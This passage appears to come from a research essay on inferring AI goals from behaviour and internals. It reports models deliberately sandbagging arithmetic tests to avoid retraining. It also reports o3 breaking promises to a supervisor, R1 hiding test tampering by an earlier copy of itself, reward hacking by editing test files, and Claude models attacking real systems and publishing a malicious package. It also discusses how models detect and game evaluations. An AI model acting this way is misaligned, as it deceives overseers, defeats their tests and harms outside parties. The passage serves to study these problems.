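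Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls it far from certain that AIs will acquire goals close to reward, partly because some training techniques can make the intended goals score nearly as well. It also doesn't treat reward as special among these goals. An AI might instead seek influence over its own future behavior. The two goals would lead to different behavior if developers openly offered a high reward for something harmful. An AI that wants reward would accept, while one that wants influence might refuse, knowing that the developers would try to remove the harmful tendency afterwards.

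Mallen and Shlegeris define motivation so broadly that some set of motivations fits any behavior. For each situation, one can posit a drive to do exactly what the AI does there, just as the greedy decomposition assigns a person a reward for whatever they do. They consider this breadth useful because it lets them treat habits and long-term plans in the same way. However, one can't predict an AI's behavior by ascribing motivations to it without also making assumptions about which motivations are likely.

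Training may change an AI's beliefs instead of its goals. Suppose an AI that wants to please its developers gets a low reward for refusing to hard-code an answer to pass a faulty test. Further training might teach it to want hard-coded answers, or to believe that the developers want them. An AI with the new belief would stop hard-coding answers if the developers convinced it that they didn't want them, but an AI with the new goal would not. Contrastive belief training, a method from 2026, uses a similar difference.

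Researchers have begun to measure how strongly training selects for a trait. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* and related work borrow from evolutionary biology, where the Price equation divides the change in a trait's average into two terms:

change in average z = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w · Δz) / w̄

For a model in training, z measures how strongly an attempt at a task shows the trait, w measures how much training reinforces the attempt, and w̄ is the average of w. The second term covers changes in the trait itself, Δz. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applied the equation to features inside a model learning to solve mathematics problems. A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with the direction of its change during training, though the size of the change varied. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) develops a formal framework for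 such training pressures. But if two traits always occur together, as heading for the coin and heading right do in the original coin game, they have the same covariance with reward, so the first term is the same for both.

The behavioral selection model has large, acknowledged gaps. In the 2026 clarification, Mallen names the AI's own reflection and deliberation as the most important omission, and says it might be the main cause of AI motivations. AIs may also pass ideas to each other through shared memory, much as people's motives come partly from their culture. The basic model also leaves out developers, who test an AI, change its training and test it again. This process could remove bad goals, or it could favor the AIs that are best at hiding them. The order of events may matter too, since an AI that gets caught cheating early in training may never try a subtler form of cheating that would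 have been rewarded.

### What behavior still rules out

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how much an observer can predict about an AI's decisions without knowing all the reasons for them. They assume that the AI has beliefs about what causes what, and chooses the decision with the best expected outcome according to those beliefs. They also assume at first that the observer knows which outcome the AI is pursuing. The observer doesn't know what the AI believes about situations outside its training.

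An AI is grounded in an environment if it has correct beliefs about the effects of every possible decision there. It is weakly predictable in a new environment if the observer can rule out at least one decision for any beliefs the AI might have that fit the evidence. It is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all decisions but one.

Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. Blood pressure also affects recovery. The AI has learned the following results for every 100 patients:

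| | Good blood pressure, recovered | Good blood pressure, not recovered | Poor blood pressure, recovered | Poor blood pressure, not recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Treatment 1 | 40 | 0 | 20 | 40 |

Now the AI has to treat patients who all take a second drug that gives them good blood pressure. This changes nothing for the 40 patients whose blood pressure would have been good anyway. For the other 60, the table doesn't contain the relevant results, so anywhere from none to all of them might recover. Treatment 1 could therefore cure between 40 and 100 patients, and treatment 0 between 20 and 80. In the worst case for treatment 1, its advantage is

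0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4

and in the worst case for treatment 0, its advantage is

0.2 − 1 = −0.8

Both numbers are negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

The 60 patients may not respond like the 40, because something hidden, such as people's attitudes to health, may affect both blood pressure and recovery. If they did respond alike, treatment 1 would clearly be better. Bellot and colleagues construct two sets of beliefs that both reproduce the table exactly. Under one, treatment 1 would cure 80 of the new patients and treatment 0 only 20. Under the other, treatment 1 would cure 40 and treatment 0 would cure 80.

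Theorem 1 extends this comparison to any change that fixes some variable at a value z. If the AI also sees a context c, such as the patient's age, the observer can rule out decision d′ if and only if some other decision d satisfies

a·y / (a + u) > (a′·y′ + u′) / (a′ + u′)

In the data for decision d, a is the share of cases in which both c and z occur, y is the average outcome in those cases on a scale from 0 to 1, and u is the share of cases in which the variable has a value other than z. The primed letters are the same quantities for d′. The left side is the worst average outcome possible under d, and the right side is the best possible under d′. Without a context, both denominators equal 1. In the medical example, the left side is then 0.4 for treatment 1 and the right side is 0.8 for treatment 0, so the condition fails. If the condition fails for every pair of decisions, the data also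 fit beliefs that would lead the AI to choose differently.

Even so, the data narrow the possible advantage of treatment 1 from between −1 and 1 to between −0.4 and 0.8. Other data would settle the question. Suppose 90 of the 100 patients already had good blood pressure, and 80 of these recovered with treatment 1 but only 30 with treatment 0. Treatment 1 would then cure at least 80 of the new patients and treatment 0 at most 40, so a competent AI would not choose treatment 0.

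The coin game is at the other extreme. No training level had the coin in the middle, so for that position a is 0 and u is 1 whatever the decision. The left side of the condition is then 0 and the right side is 1, so nothing can be ruled out. If the coin were placed at random in 2 percent of the levels, the two sides would hardly change, although this had a large effect on the real agent. The theorem covers every hidden cause that the AI might believe in, but a real network may learn something much simpler.

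Bellot and colleagues also prove that observing an AI in several environments can tighten the bounds. But if the AI learns only that something about its patients has changed, and not how, its past behavior rules out nothing. Even in the original environment, an observer can't determine some of the AI's beliefs. If the AI expects a patient to recover with probability 0.7, it may believe that the same patient's probability of recovery would have been up to 0.3 higher or 0.7 lower as a member of another group. This range always includes no difference, so an observer can never conclude from such behavior that the AI intends to be unfair.

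The results weaken gradually as the assumptions are relaxed. If the AI's beliefs about the training environment may be slightly wrong, the bounds of −0.4 and −0.8 become −0.55 and −0.88 for one choice of error. Bellot and colleagues also consider an AI that has learned a substitute for the intended goal. If at least 90 percent of the truly successful cases also count as successes under the substitute, the bounds are −0.64 and −0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the two goals are related, both bounds fall to −1, and behavior no longer helps predict the AI's choice.

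### Tests that a model can recognize

A test may also differ from real use in ways that the model can detect. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) calls a model evaluation-aware if its policy depends on a signal Z that carries some information about whether the model is being tested. The model need not understand that it is in a test, so the definition also covers a model that behaves badly whenever a prompt lacks the usual formatting of a test.

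For any hypothesis about a model, the indistinguishability set contains all the hypotheses that would give the same distribution of test results. Santos-Grueiro proves that a test can't identify the right hypothesis under three assumptions:

- the test covers a finite set of interactions
- some hypotheses allow the model's behavior to depend on the signal
- two different hypotheses agree on all tested interactions and disagree elsewhere

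The last assumption contains most of the theorem, since two models that behave identically in every test will get the same results. The proof doesn't need the second assumption. The coin agent could not know it was in a test, and its behavior still changed when the levels did. Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as a conditional and illustrative result, and it is probably most useful as a reminder of what a passed test does not establish.

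However, evaluation awareness makes the problem harder to fix, because more tests don't help if they all carry the same sign of testing. In one simulation, agents had to cross a bridge over lava. The bridge always had guardrails in the tests, but only half the time in deployment. One agent was careful everywhere, and another took a risky shortcut when it saw few guardrails. In 100,000 test runs each, the careful agent failed 0.009 percent of the time and the other 0.008 percent. In deployment, they failed 0.024 and 48 percent of the time. Santos-Grueiro also shows with a small language model that perfect compliance in a test can depend on an explicit sign of testing.

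A second result limits how far behavior can differ between tests and deployment:

V ≤ √(2 · I)

V is the largest difference between tests and deployment in the probability of any set of actions. I is the information the model's observations contain about whether it is in a test, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If the observations contain 0.02 nats, V is at most 0.2, so an action the model takes 1 percent of the time in tests could occur up to 21 percent of the time in deployment. To guarantee a difference below a tenth of a percentage point, a developer would have to keep the information below 0.0000005 nats. This bound doesn't assume its conclusion, and it gives developers a reason to make tests realistic. But it counts everything the model can observe, including any difference between test tasks and real ones, so it would be very hard to apply to rare and catastrophic actions.

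Recent measurements suggest that a model's behavior in a test depends more on what it thinks is being tested than on whether it thinks it is in a test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models at OpenAI on long tasks in which an agent runs into warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six did worse in the tests than in comparable real use, whereas models that behave well only under observation would be expected to do better in the tests. Telling the models that they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them the correct purpose of the test substantially improved their results, and telling them a wrong purpose made the results substantially worse.

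One of Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5.2, reacted more strongly. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave it a task that tempts models to cheat, and it cheated in 34 percent of runs. Adding one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior reduced this to 7 percent. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The two studies may be compatible, because the added line also hints at what the benchmark measures. The work took a couple of days and used a single task, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

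Models also often recognize tests in Anthropic's own audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) focuses on a figure from the company's report on Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 percent of the audit transcripts, readings of the model's internal state linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behavior. Without one, readers can't tell whether the audits make the model look safer or less safe than it is.

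### Which ambiguities further testing can remove

These results make nearly the opposite assumptions from Armstrong and Mindermann's 2017 theorem, which assumes that the observer knows all of the agent's behavior but nothing about its rationality. Bellot and colleagues assume that the AI is rational and its goal is known, but that the observer sees only some environments.

| | What the observer knows | What remains open | Whether more observation helps |
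|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 theorem | The complete policy | Both the planner and the reward function | No |
| Coin game | Rewards and behavior on the training levels | Which goal the agent learned | Yes, on levels that separate the coin from the right-hand end |
| Bellot and colleagues | The goal, a rational planner, and behavior in some environments | The AI's beliefs about new situations | Yes, in environments that resemble the new one |
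| Santos-Grueiro | Behavior in tests | Behavior when the signs of a test are missing | Only if some of the observations lack those signs |

Suppose a developer could observe a model in every situation, including real use. The last three ambiguities would no longer matter for prediction, because the developer would see what the model does. The planner and the reward function would still be unknown, so the developer couldn't say whether the coin agent's goal is to be at the right-hand end or to get the coin, which it looks for badly. But a developer who only needs to know whether a model will disable its oversight would need to know only the policy.

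In practice, nobody can observe a model in every situation, and the most important situations are among the hardest to stage. A developer can't safely give a model a real opportunity to take power, and a capable model may recognize a fake one.

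## Experiments that separate goals by changing what a model believes or faces

Langosco and colleagues learned a great deal about their agent's goal by moving the coin, because the agent would then act differently depending on which of the two possible goals it had. They had learned little from watching it finish ordinary levels, where both goals led to the same actions.

An experimenter can often distinguish between a language model's possible goals by changing what the model believes. Suppose one model writes compact code because its users like compact code, and another does so because it expects an automated grader to reward it. The two models behave alike as long as both believe that the users and the grader want the same thing. If an experimenter convinces both models that the grader prefers longer code but the users still prefer compact code, only the second model has a reason to change.

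The models' responses to these changes are still behavior, so the 2017 theorem still applies. A model that switches to longer code may want to please the grader, or it may want to annoy the grader but be very bad at doing so. Experimenters exclude the second possibility by assuming that the planner stays the same when the belief changes, and that models tend to do what they believe will further their goals. These assumptions are much weaker than full rationality, and they are enough to answer some questions.

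### Changing beliefs about the grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research used this approach to measure reward-seeking. They define reward-seeking as how much a model's behavior causally depends on its beliefs about what its grader prefers. The grader can be a program that scores outputs in training, scores a test, or monitors the model in use.

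A model sometimes reveals this dependence when the prompt mentions a grader. The researchers asked a version of OpenAI's o3 from late in training for a random odd number and attached data describing a grader that rewarded even numbers. It reasoned about the grader and answered 4. But a capable model may not believe such a prompt, or may recognize it as a test. In one transcript, a model sided with the users because it thought graders would reward that, and a prompt-based test would count it as loyal to users.

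The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs by training them further on articles, memos and transcripts that treated a false claim as true, for example that OpenAI's grader gives higher scores to code with single quotes. A language model wrote about 4,600 documents, or 10 million tokens (words and pieces of words), for each claim. The documents described what somebody preferred and never how AI models behave, so that a model couldn't simply copy the behavior it read about. The preferences concerned three matters of taste in the programming language Python, such as whether to build a list with a loop or with a more compact expression called a comprehension.

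Teaching a model one such belief did not separate the goals. The researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model, to please either the users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. All three changed their style by about the same amount, whichever party the documents described. Their written reasoning showed why. The version trained to please the leadership had read about a fictional European regulation requiring comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership must want to comply with European law, so it wrote comprehensions. A model that wants to serve its users could similarly treat a grader's preferences as evidence of what the users want.

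The solution was to teach two opposed preferences at once, and to do it twice with the roles exchanged. One copy of a model reads that the grader prefers comprehensions and the users prefer loops. Another copy reads the reverse, in the same number of documents and almost exactly the same number of tokens. The grader gap is

R(G_f, D_¬f) − R(G_¬f, D_f)

where R is how often the model's code has feature f, G is the grader's preference, D is the other party's, and ¬f is the opposite of f. Some made-up rates for comprehensions show how the subtraction works:

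| What drives the model | Grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops | Grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A habit of writing comprehensions | 70% | 70% | 0 points |
| Pleasing the users | 10% | 90% | −80 points |
| Pleasing the grader | 90% | 10% | 80 points |

A fixed habit cancels out, however strong it is. Anything in the documents that makes comprehensions come to mind more easily also cancels out, as long as its effect is equal in both sets.

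### Models with known dispositions

To test whether the gap measures what it should, the researchers returned to the three versions of gpt-oss-120b. On short Python tasks, each version favored the party it had learned to please over every rival. For example, the grader-pleasing version had a gap of 81 points against the users.

On three other sets of tasks, however, the user-pleasing version slightly favored the grader over the users. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the version rather than the method, because the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned toward the grader and this version had learned its new goal least well. When asked directly whom it tried to please, it named the users 82 percent of the time, while the other two versions named their own party 99 and 94 percent of the time. It also favored the users more than the original model did. The explanation is plausible, but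 it means that a change in the gap is better evidence than its sign, and a developer who measured only the finished model would have drawn the wrong conclusion on those tasks.

Two models from Redwood Research provided a more independent test. Redwood had rewarded them for code that passed its tests, and both had learned to edit the files containing the tests. The table gives the average grader gap for comprehensions on short Python tasks, across three opposing parties:

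| | Before reward-hacking training | After |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The documents never mentioned editing test files, so the larger gaps suggest that the models had learned something more general than that trick. Before seeing these numbers, Redwood's staff also had the impression that gpt-oss-120b had adopted reward hacking more thoroughly than Kimi K2.5. The Kimi result is still hard to interpret. The documents were about OpenAI's grader and leadership, and there is little reason to expect those to influence a model from another company. Kimi's gaps were also small or even negative on one set of tasks.

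### The training of o3

The main experiment used four checkpoints of o3, saved at successive stages of a training run that aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three matters of style, six pairs of parties and both directions. The fourth party was European law, which they included because a model should have little reason to please it.

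Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favor grew between o3's earliest and latest checkpoints, whether the opposing party was users, leadership or European law. The estimated probability of growth was above 99.9 percent in all three cases. The gaps among those three parties changed much less, so training had not just made o3 more responsive to any preference it read about. But the growth was uneven, and on coding tasks with an ethical dilemma, the estimated probability that the grader had gained on users was only 17 percent.

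The researchers then tested honesty instead of matters of taste. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership insisted on honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. In the test, the model needed a certain tool to finish a programming task, and could get access to it only by promising a supervisor not to use it.

| Checkpoint | Broken promises if the grader rewards finishing | Broken promises if the grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
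|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

For averages across tasks, the researchers convert each rate r to log-odds, ln(r / (1 − r)), because a rate that is already near 0 or 100 percent has little room to move. The late checkpoint's gap is then

ln(0.87 / 0.13) − ln(0.09 / 0.91) = 1.90 + 2.31 = 4.21

and the early checkpoint's is 0.75. In other words, reversing the beliefs multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 early in training and by about 68 late in training. A second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator, gave a similar pattern.

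The late checkpoint had broken its promise at close to the 87 percent rate before it read any of the documents, so the documents did not make it dishonest. The belief that the grader rewards honesty led it to keep its word most of the time, and a developer who saw only that behavior might have been quite satisfied with it.

### What the grader gap takes for granted

Unless the model remembers what both parties want, the subtraction can't rule out the charitable explanation that it is trying to serve the other party. The model clearly did remember in one transcript, where the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership counted any broken commitment as a failure, reasoned that the grader would run the unit tests, made the promise and then used the tool. In another, it recalled which quotation marks the grader liked but never mentioned that the leadership preferred different ones, so it may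 not have seen a conflict.

Better recall alone could also make the gap grow, since later checkpoints mentioned the documents in their reasoning more often than earlier ones. The gap still grew when the researchers counted only answers that recalled the preferences correctly, but on ten of the 14 sets of tasks, this filter kept at most 1.1 percent of the earliest checkpoint's answers. Another possible explanation is that code makes a model think of graders more readily than of users or executives. The researchers suggest testing this by setting the grader against Python's official style guide, but they haven't done so.

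The method assumes that the extra training changes the intended beliefs and nothing else important, and that what the documents call a grader matches whatever the model has learned to track. The researchers did not compare the models before and after on a broad range of unrelated prompts. They also needed many attempts to find documents that worked, so a small gap in a new model could mean either that it isn't reward-seeking or that the documents didn't work. The evidence for growth comes from a single training run.

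Even a perfect measurement of reward-seeking would not distinguish between two important goals. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a summary on OpenAI's alignment blog, acknowledges that the definition of reward-seeking covers both models that want the grader's approval for its own sake and models that want it as a means, perhaps to avoid modification or gain influence later. Both kinds do what they believe the grader rewards as long as the grade affects their future. Their goals are also two of those that fit training equally well in the behavioral selection model. Researchers could in principle separate them with the same technique, by convincing a model that its grade has no effect on its future and checking whether it still tries to please the grader.

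### Explaining a single suspicious act

The grader gap describes a general tendency, but a developer may need to explain a single alarming action. If a model put a bug into the code that monitors it, for example, the developer would need to know whether the model was scheming or had made a mistake. Aditya Singh and Gerson Kroiz (2026), advised by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, call this kind of investigation "model incrimination", although it can also clear the model.

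In their protocol, investigators first read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts, to collect possible motives. They then edit the prompt or the environment to add or remove a reason for each motive, and see whether the behavior changes. *Model Incrimination* (2026), the resulting conference paper, applies the protocol to six environments. Since nobody knows the true motive in any of them, the paper uses agreement between independent experiments as its standard of evidence.

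In one environment, Kimi K2.5 has to improve an email asking investors to fund a company in Myanmar. It finds in the company's files that the main client uses the product to monitor an ethnic minority. The model added a warning to the email in 65 percent of runs, and never did so when the files contained nothing troubling, so the surveillance triggered the warning. But the model could have added it because the surveillance is wrong, because it may be illegal, or because investors could lose money.

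Singh and Kroiz removed the ethically troubling content by having the product track vehicles instead of people, which reduced the warning rate to 35 percent. This had about three times the effect of any other single edit. The rate came close to zero, at about 3 percent, only when they removed several reasons together.

Some reasons had little visible effect until others were removed. With all the other reasons present, moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden reduced the warning rate only from 65 to 59 percent. After the investigators had removed several of them, including signs that the company was misleading investors, the same move reduced the rate from 19 to 3 percent. Someone who tested each reason separately would probably have concluded that the country didn't matter.

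The investigators also left the files alone and changed who would receive the email:

| Recipient | Runs with a warning |
|---|---|
| The company's board | 88% |
| New investors | 65% |
| A company considering a takeover | 56% |
| A reporter | 29% |
| A licensing regulator | 23% |
| Readers of an internal newsletter | 16% |
| Landlords | 11% |

If a model objected to surveillance and simply wanted the truth to come out, we would expect it to warn a reporter or a regulator at least as often as an investor. Singh and Kroiz conclude that Kimi K2.5 mainly warns people who might otherwise make a costly decision without the facts. Its high rate of warning the board fits this conclusion, but would also fit a goal of stopping the surveillance, which the board is well placed to do, so its low rate of warning the regulator is more informative.

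The model's explanations depended on how the investigators asked. In the notes it had to write when changing the email, it cited investor protection in every run, legal compliance in 97 percent and ethics in 84 percent. When it had to rank its motives, it most often put human rights first. Ethics was only the third most cited motive in the notes, although removing the ethical content had the largest effect.

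Another experiment suggests that a model acted out of something like loyalty to itself. While taking a test, the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 found a note from an earlier copy of itself, which had made the questions too easy so that nobody could assess the models for use in autonomous weapons. Asked whether it had noticed anything suspicious, R1 hid the tampering in 46.9 percent of runs. When the note came from an employee instead, R1 hid the tampering in only 7.4 percent of runs, a far larger drop than in other models. If R1's motive were opposition to weapons, it shouldn't matter much who had tampered with the test.

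R1 expressed doubts about the note at similar rates in both versions, 12.2 and 16.6 percent, which suggests that it didn't simply find its own note more credible. The investigators infer that R1 wanted to be consistent with what its earlier copy had done. But the effect shrank considerably when they deleted the note's closing line, in which the earlier copy hoped the reader would understand, so what looks like a stable motive may depend on that one line.

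### Did o3 want to be deployed?

A dispute over o3 resembles the pairs of goal and irrationality in the 2017 theorem. Apollo Research designed a test in which a model answers arithmetic questions after reading in a document that, if it scores above 50 percent, its developers will not deploy it and will train it to forget arithmetic. Some models give wrong answers on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In Singh and Kroiz's version, R1 sandbagged in 60.5 percent of runs and o3 in 31.6 percent.

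A model might sandbag because it wants to be deployed and pursues this competently, or because it wants to do what the user asks and is confused about what that is. According to the prompt, the developers want to see whether the model can be deployed, and a reader could take the document as instructions for getting it deployed. In its reasoning, R1 goes back and forth over whether to read the document that way before deciding to get at least five of ten answers wrong.

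The investigators tried two ways of removing the confusion without telling the models not to sandbag. In the first, they deleted the sentence about deployment from the prompt, made the document longer and marked the consequences as a note for developers only. In the second, they presented the consequences as text that a developer had deleted to hide it from models, and added a remark that the policy still applied. A model whose goal is deployment would still have the same reason to fail, but both edits make clear that the prompt isn't asking for failure. With these edits, sandbagging fell to 4.2 percent in R1 and to zero in o3. The investigators at first concluded that ambiguous instructions fully explained both models' behavior.

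A researcher who worked on *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* disagreed. That 2025 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI had also found o3 sandbagging, and it had varied both the wording of the prompt and the consequences of a high score. The researcher relied mainly on the tests that varied the consequences. A model that mistakes a threshold for an instruction should make the same mistake when the only consequence of crossing it is a loss of points or an updated spreadsheet, but o3 did not sandbag in those cases.

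A defender of the confusion explanation replied that every prompt in the published comparison of consequences seemed to include the sentence about deployment. That sentence could have suggested that the user wanted deployment, so that only consequences for deployment would confuse the model. The critic then shared results from the study's broader tests, which had also paired the consequences with prompts that lacked the sentence. Across seven wordings, o3 still didn't sandbag significantly when the consequences involved points or a spreadsheet. But when high scores led to the original consequences, it scored 10.6 percentage points lower with a minimal prompt and 9.9 lower with a prompt that mentioned only testing capabilities. The defender accepted that this answered the objection and withdrew the claim that confusion explained all of o3's behavior.

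The critic also objected to this style of argument in general, because some combination of edits can almost always make a model's misbehavior disappear, and one can usually describe what the edits removed as confusion. Models also tend to convince themselves that the user wants what they were going to do anyway, so a confused chain of thought may result from the very goal it seems to rule out. The critic would not find such edits reassuring if developers caught a model sandbagging in earnest.

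The defender replied that the team had developed its edits on R1 and then applied them to o3 once, unchanged, so it had not searched for something that worked. That answers the charge of cherry-picking, but both edits also made it clearer that the developers wanted an honest score. A model that mildly wanted to be deployed, but not enough to plainly defy its developers, would then stop sandbagging, just as a confused model would. The edits are therefore good evidence against a strong wish to be deployed, but not against a weak one.

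The two sides' results are compatible, since the critic claimed only that some of o3's sandbagging reflects a wish to be deployed. That may be the wrong wish to attribute to o3, because with another prompt it scored 14.4 points lower when the only consequence was forgetting arithmetic, and 5.1 points lower when the only consequence was not being deployed. For R1, the confusion explanation still stands, but the defender agreed that the critic's comparison was worth running on R1 too.

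### Motives in real attacks

In 2026, Anthropic had to explain why several Claude models had broken into other organizations' computer systems during security exercises. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic first reported that the models had apparently believed the real targets were part of the exercise, as they repeatedly wrote in their reasoning. It later regretted making such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed.

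The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used a password that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. Either the model really believed all this was a simulation, or it would have continued whatever it believed.

Anthropic first showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs the model had received, one at a time. The copies judged 79 percent of these outputs to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labeled such evidence as real after only about 1 in 100 of its actions. This suggests that the model was able to recognize the real internet but mostly didn't do so in context.

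The company then replayed the transcript from the moment the model settled on its plan, but changed the evidence the model saw. When that evidence included signs of a real system, the model wrote that its target might be real in 88 percent of replays, up from about 11 percent. It still acted outside the exercise in about 45 percent of these replays, much as before. If the model's mistaken belief that it was in a simulation had been the only cause, the attacks should have become rarer. But when one added line stated outright that the host was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22 percent of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

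Anthropic's diagnosis combines biased reasoning, meaning that the model read evidence in whatever way let it continue, with recklessness. The results fit neither an innocent mistake nor complete indifference. In the terms of the 2017 theorem, biased reasoning is a fault in the planner, while recklessness suggests a reward function that gives little weight to outsiders. A model that cares about outsiders, but whose biased reasoning leads it to conclude that none are involved, could behave just like one that cares about them only when told explicitly that they are involved. The replays don't show how much biased reasoning or recklessness was present.

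Claude Opus 4.7 responded to a different kind of edit. It had attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target, and it had recognized that the company was real. It engaged the company's system in 69 percent of replays before a registration record of a long-established business was added, and in 67 percent after. A banner forbidding access reduced this to 23 percent, and nearly all of that was only reading. A note from the operator stopped it completely, so the model seems to have been mistaken about what it was permitted to do.

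All these replays begin in the middle of a long attack, so they may partly measure the model's tendency to continue what it was already doing. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope, the model stopped 90 percent of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next move, but only 40 percent of the time if three of its own turns came in between. Because a goal or a belief would not normally fade so quickly, the model may simply have been following the pattern of the rest of the transcript.

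### The assumption that decided each case

In each experiment, rival explanations predicted different behavior, but only under an assumption about how the model turns goals into actions or how an edit affects the model. Højmark and colleagues could check their assumption against models they had trained to have particular goals. The other investigators had no such models and relied on agreement among several methods, which helps only if the methods don't share a mistake.

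| Case | Rival explanations | Assumption that broke the tie |
|---|---|---|
| o3 checkpoints | Pleasing the grader, or serving users and developers | The documents changed only the intended beliefs, and the model recalled both parties' preferences |
| Kimi K2.5's warnings | Ethics, law or protection of investors | Each edit removed one reason and left the others as strong as before |
| R1's silence about tampering | Opposition to weapons, or consistency with its earlier copy | Opposition to weapons would not depend on who had tampered |
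| o3's low scores, according to the defender | Confusion, or a wish to be deployed | Clarifying what the user wants doesn't weaken a wish to be deployed |
| o3's low scores, according to the critic | The same | A confused model would be confused whatever the consequences |
| Mythos 5's attack | An innocent mistake, or disregard for evidence | An innocently mistaken model would attack less often as signs of reality accumulated |
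| Opus 4.7's attack | Belief that it had permission, or indifference to permission | An indifferent model would ignore a banner forbidding access |

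## Whether a model's internals reveal its goal

The investigations of o3 and Kimi K2.5 relied on what the models wrote and did. A developer also has a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and can record its activations (the numbers the network computes while processing an input). The 2017 theorem doesn't cover this evidence because it is about policies, and two systems with the same policy can compute it in different ways.

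Suppose two programs make the decisions of the person on the sofa. The first stores a benefit of 4 and has the person exercise whenever that exceeds the day's effort. The second stores 6, multiplies it by 0.7 and applies the same rule to the result, 4.2. If the effort is 5 on weekdays and 3 at weekends, the two programs behave identically, but anyone who reads the code can tell them apart. A reader can also change the first program's 4 to a 6, and the person will then exercise every day. This edit shows what the planner does with a different reward function, which no record of behavior can show. It would also reveal a planner that ignores its reward function, because the behavior would stay the same.

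But nothing in the second program marks the 0.7 as a bias. It could also be part of the goal of someone who really cares less about tomorrow. If a program stores only the number 4.2, reading it won't show whether that number was calculated as 6 times 0.7. Deciding which part of a computation is the goal and which is the planner still takes a normative assumption, as it did for behavior.

### Many explanations of one small network

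Neural networks have no readable code, so researchers first have to work out what algorithm a network has learned, which is called mechanistic interpretability. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the field's usual criteria lead to a single answer.

"Everything, Everywhere, All at Once: Is Mechanistic Interpretability Identifiable?" (Méloux et al., 2025) studies a tiny network trained to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, which made it small enough to check every circuit, meaning every part of the network that connects the inputs to the output. Of these circuits, 85 computed XOR correctly with the rest of the network removed. Each of the 85 had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations as a combination of logic gates, for a total of 45,543.

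They also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and searching the network for activations that matched the intermediate steps. A match was perfect if changing a step of the algorithm always had the same effect on the output as changing the matching activations. Both algorithms had perfect matches, for a total of 159.

When the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of interpretations. Simplicity didn't single out one explanation, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is reason enough to reject a completely different account of a network.

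*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example in which a preference for simplicity can't identify the right explanation of a network, but an intervention can. The network copies its input X to two nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. If we delete B, the output still equals X, so A alone seems to explain the behavior. So does B alone, and the two explanations are equally simple. But if we force A to 0 and leave everything else running, the full network still outputs X, because B still copies it, whereas a network with only A would always output 0. Forcing B to 0 rules out B alone in the same way, so only the explanation with both nodes remains. The right intervention removes the ambiguity here, as the choice of environments does for Amin and Singh.

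Later studies of language models differ on how much the problem matters. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found multiple circuits in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, but the circuits computed the same function, so the choice among them would matter little. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found circuits that were not interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found, in models from three families, that alternative circuits are common when a model has low confidence in its answer and less common when it has high confidence.

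A theorem in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) is closer to Armstrong and Mindermann's. To claim that a network implements an algorithm, a researcher needs a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. The theorem shows that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the map may be arbitrarily complicated. Sutter, Minder and colleagues also found a perfect match between an algorithm for a grammatical task and language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. The map alone produces this match, much as the constant planner in the 2017 proof produces the same behavior whatever the reward.

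The problem disappears if the map has to be linear, but then the researcher must assume that networks store information linearly. That assumption may be reasonable for language models. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that uses a nonlinear representation of a causal variable.

### A map inside a language model

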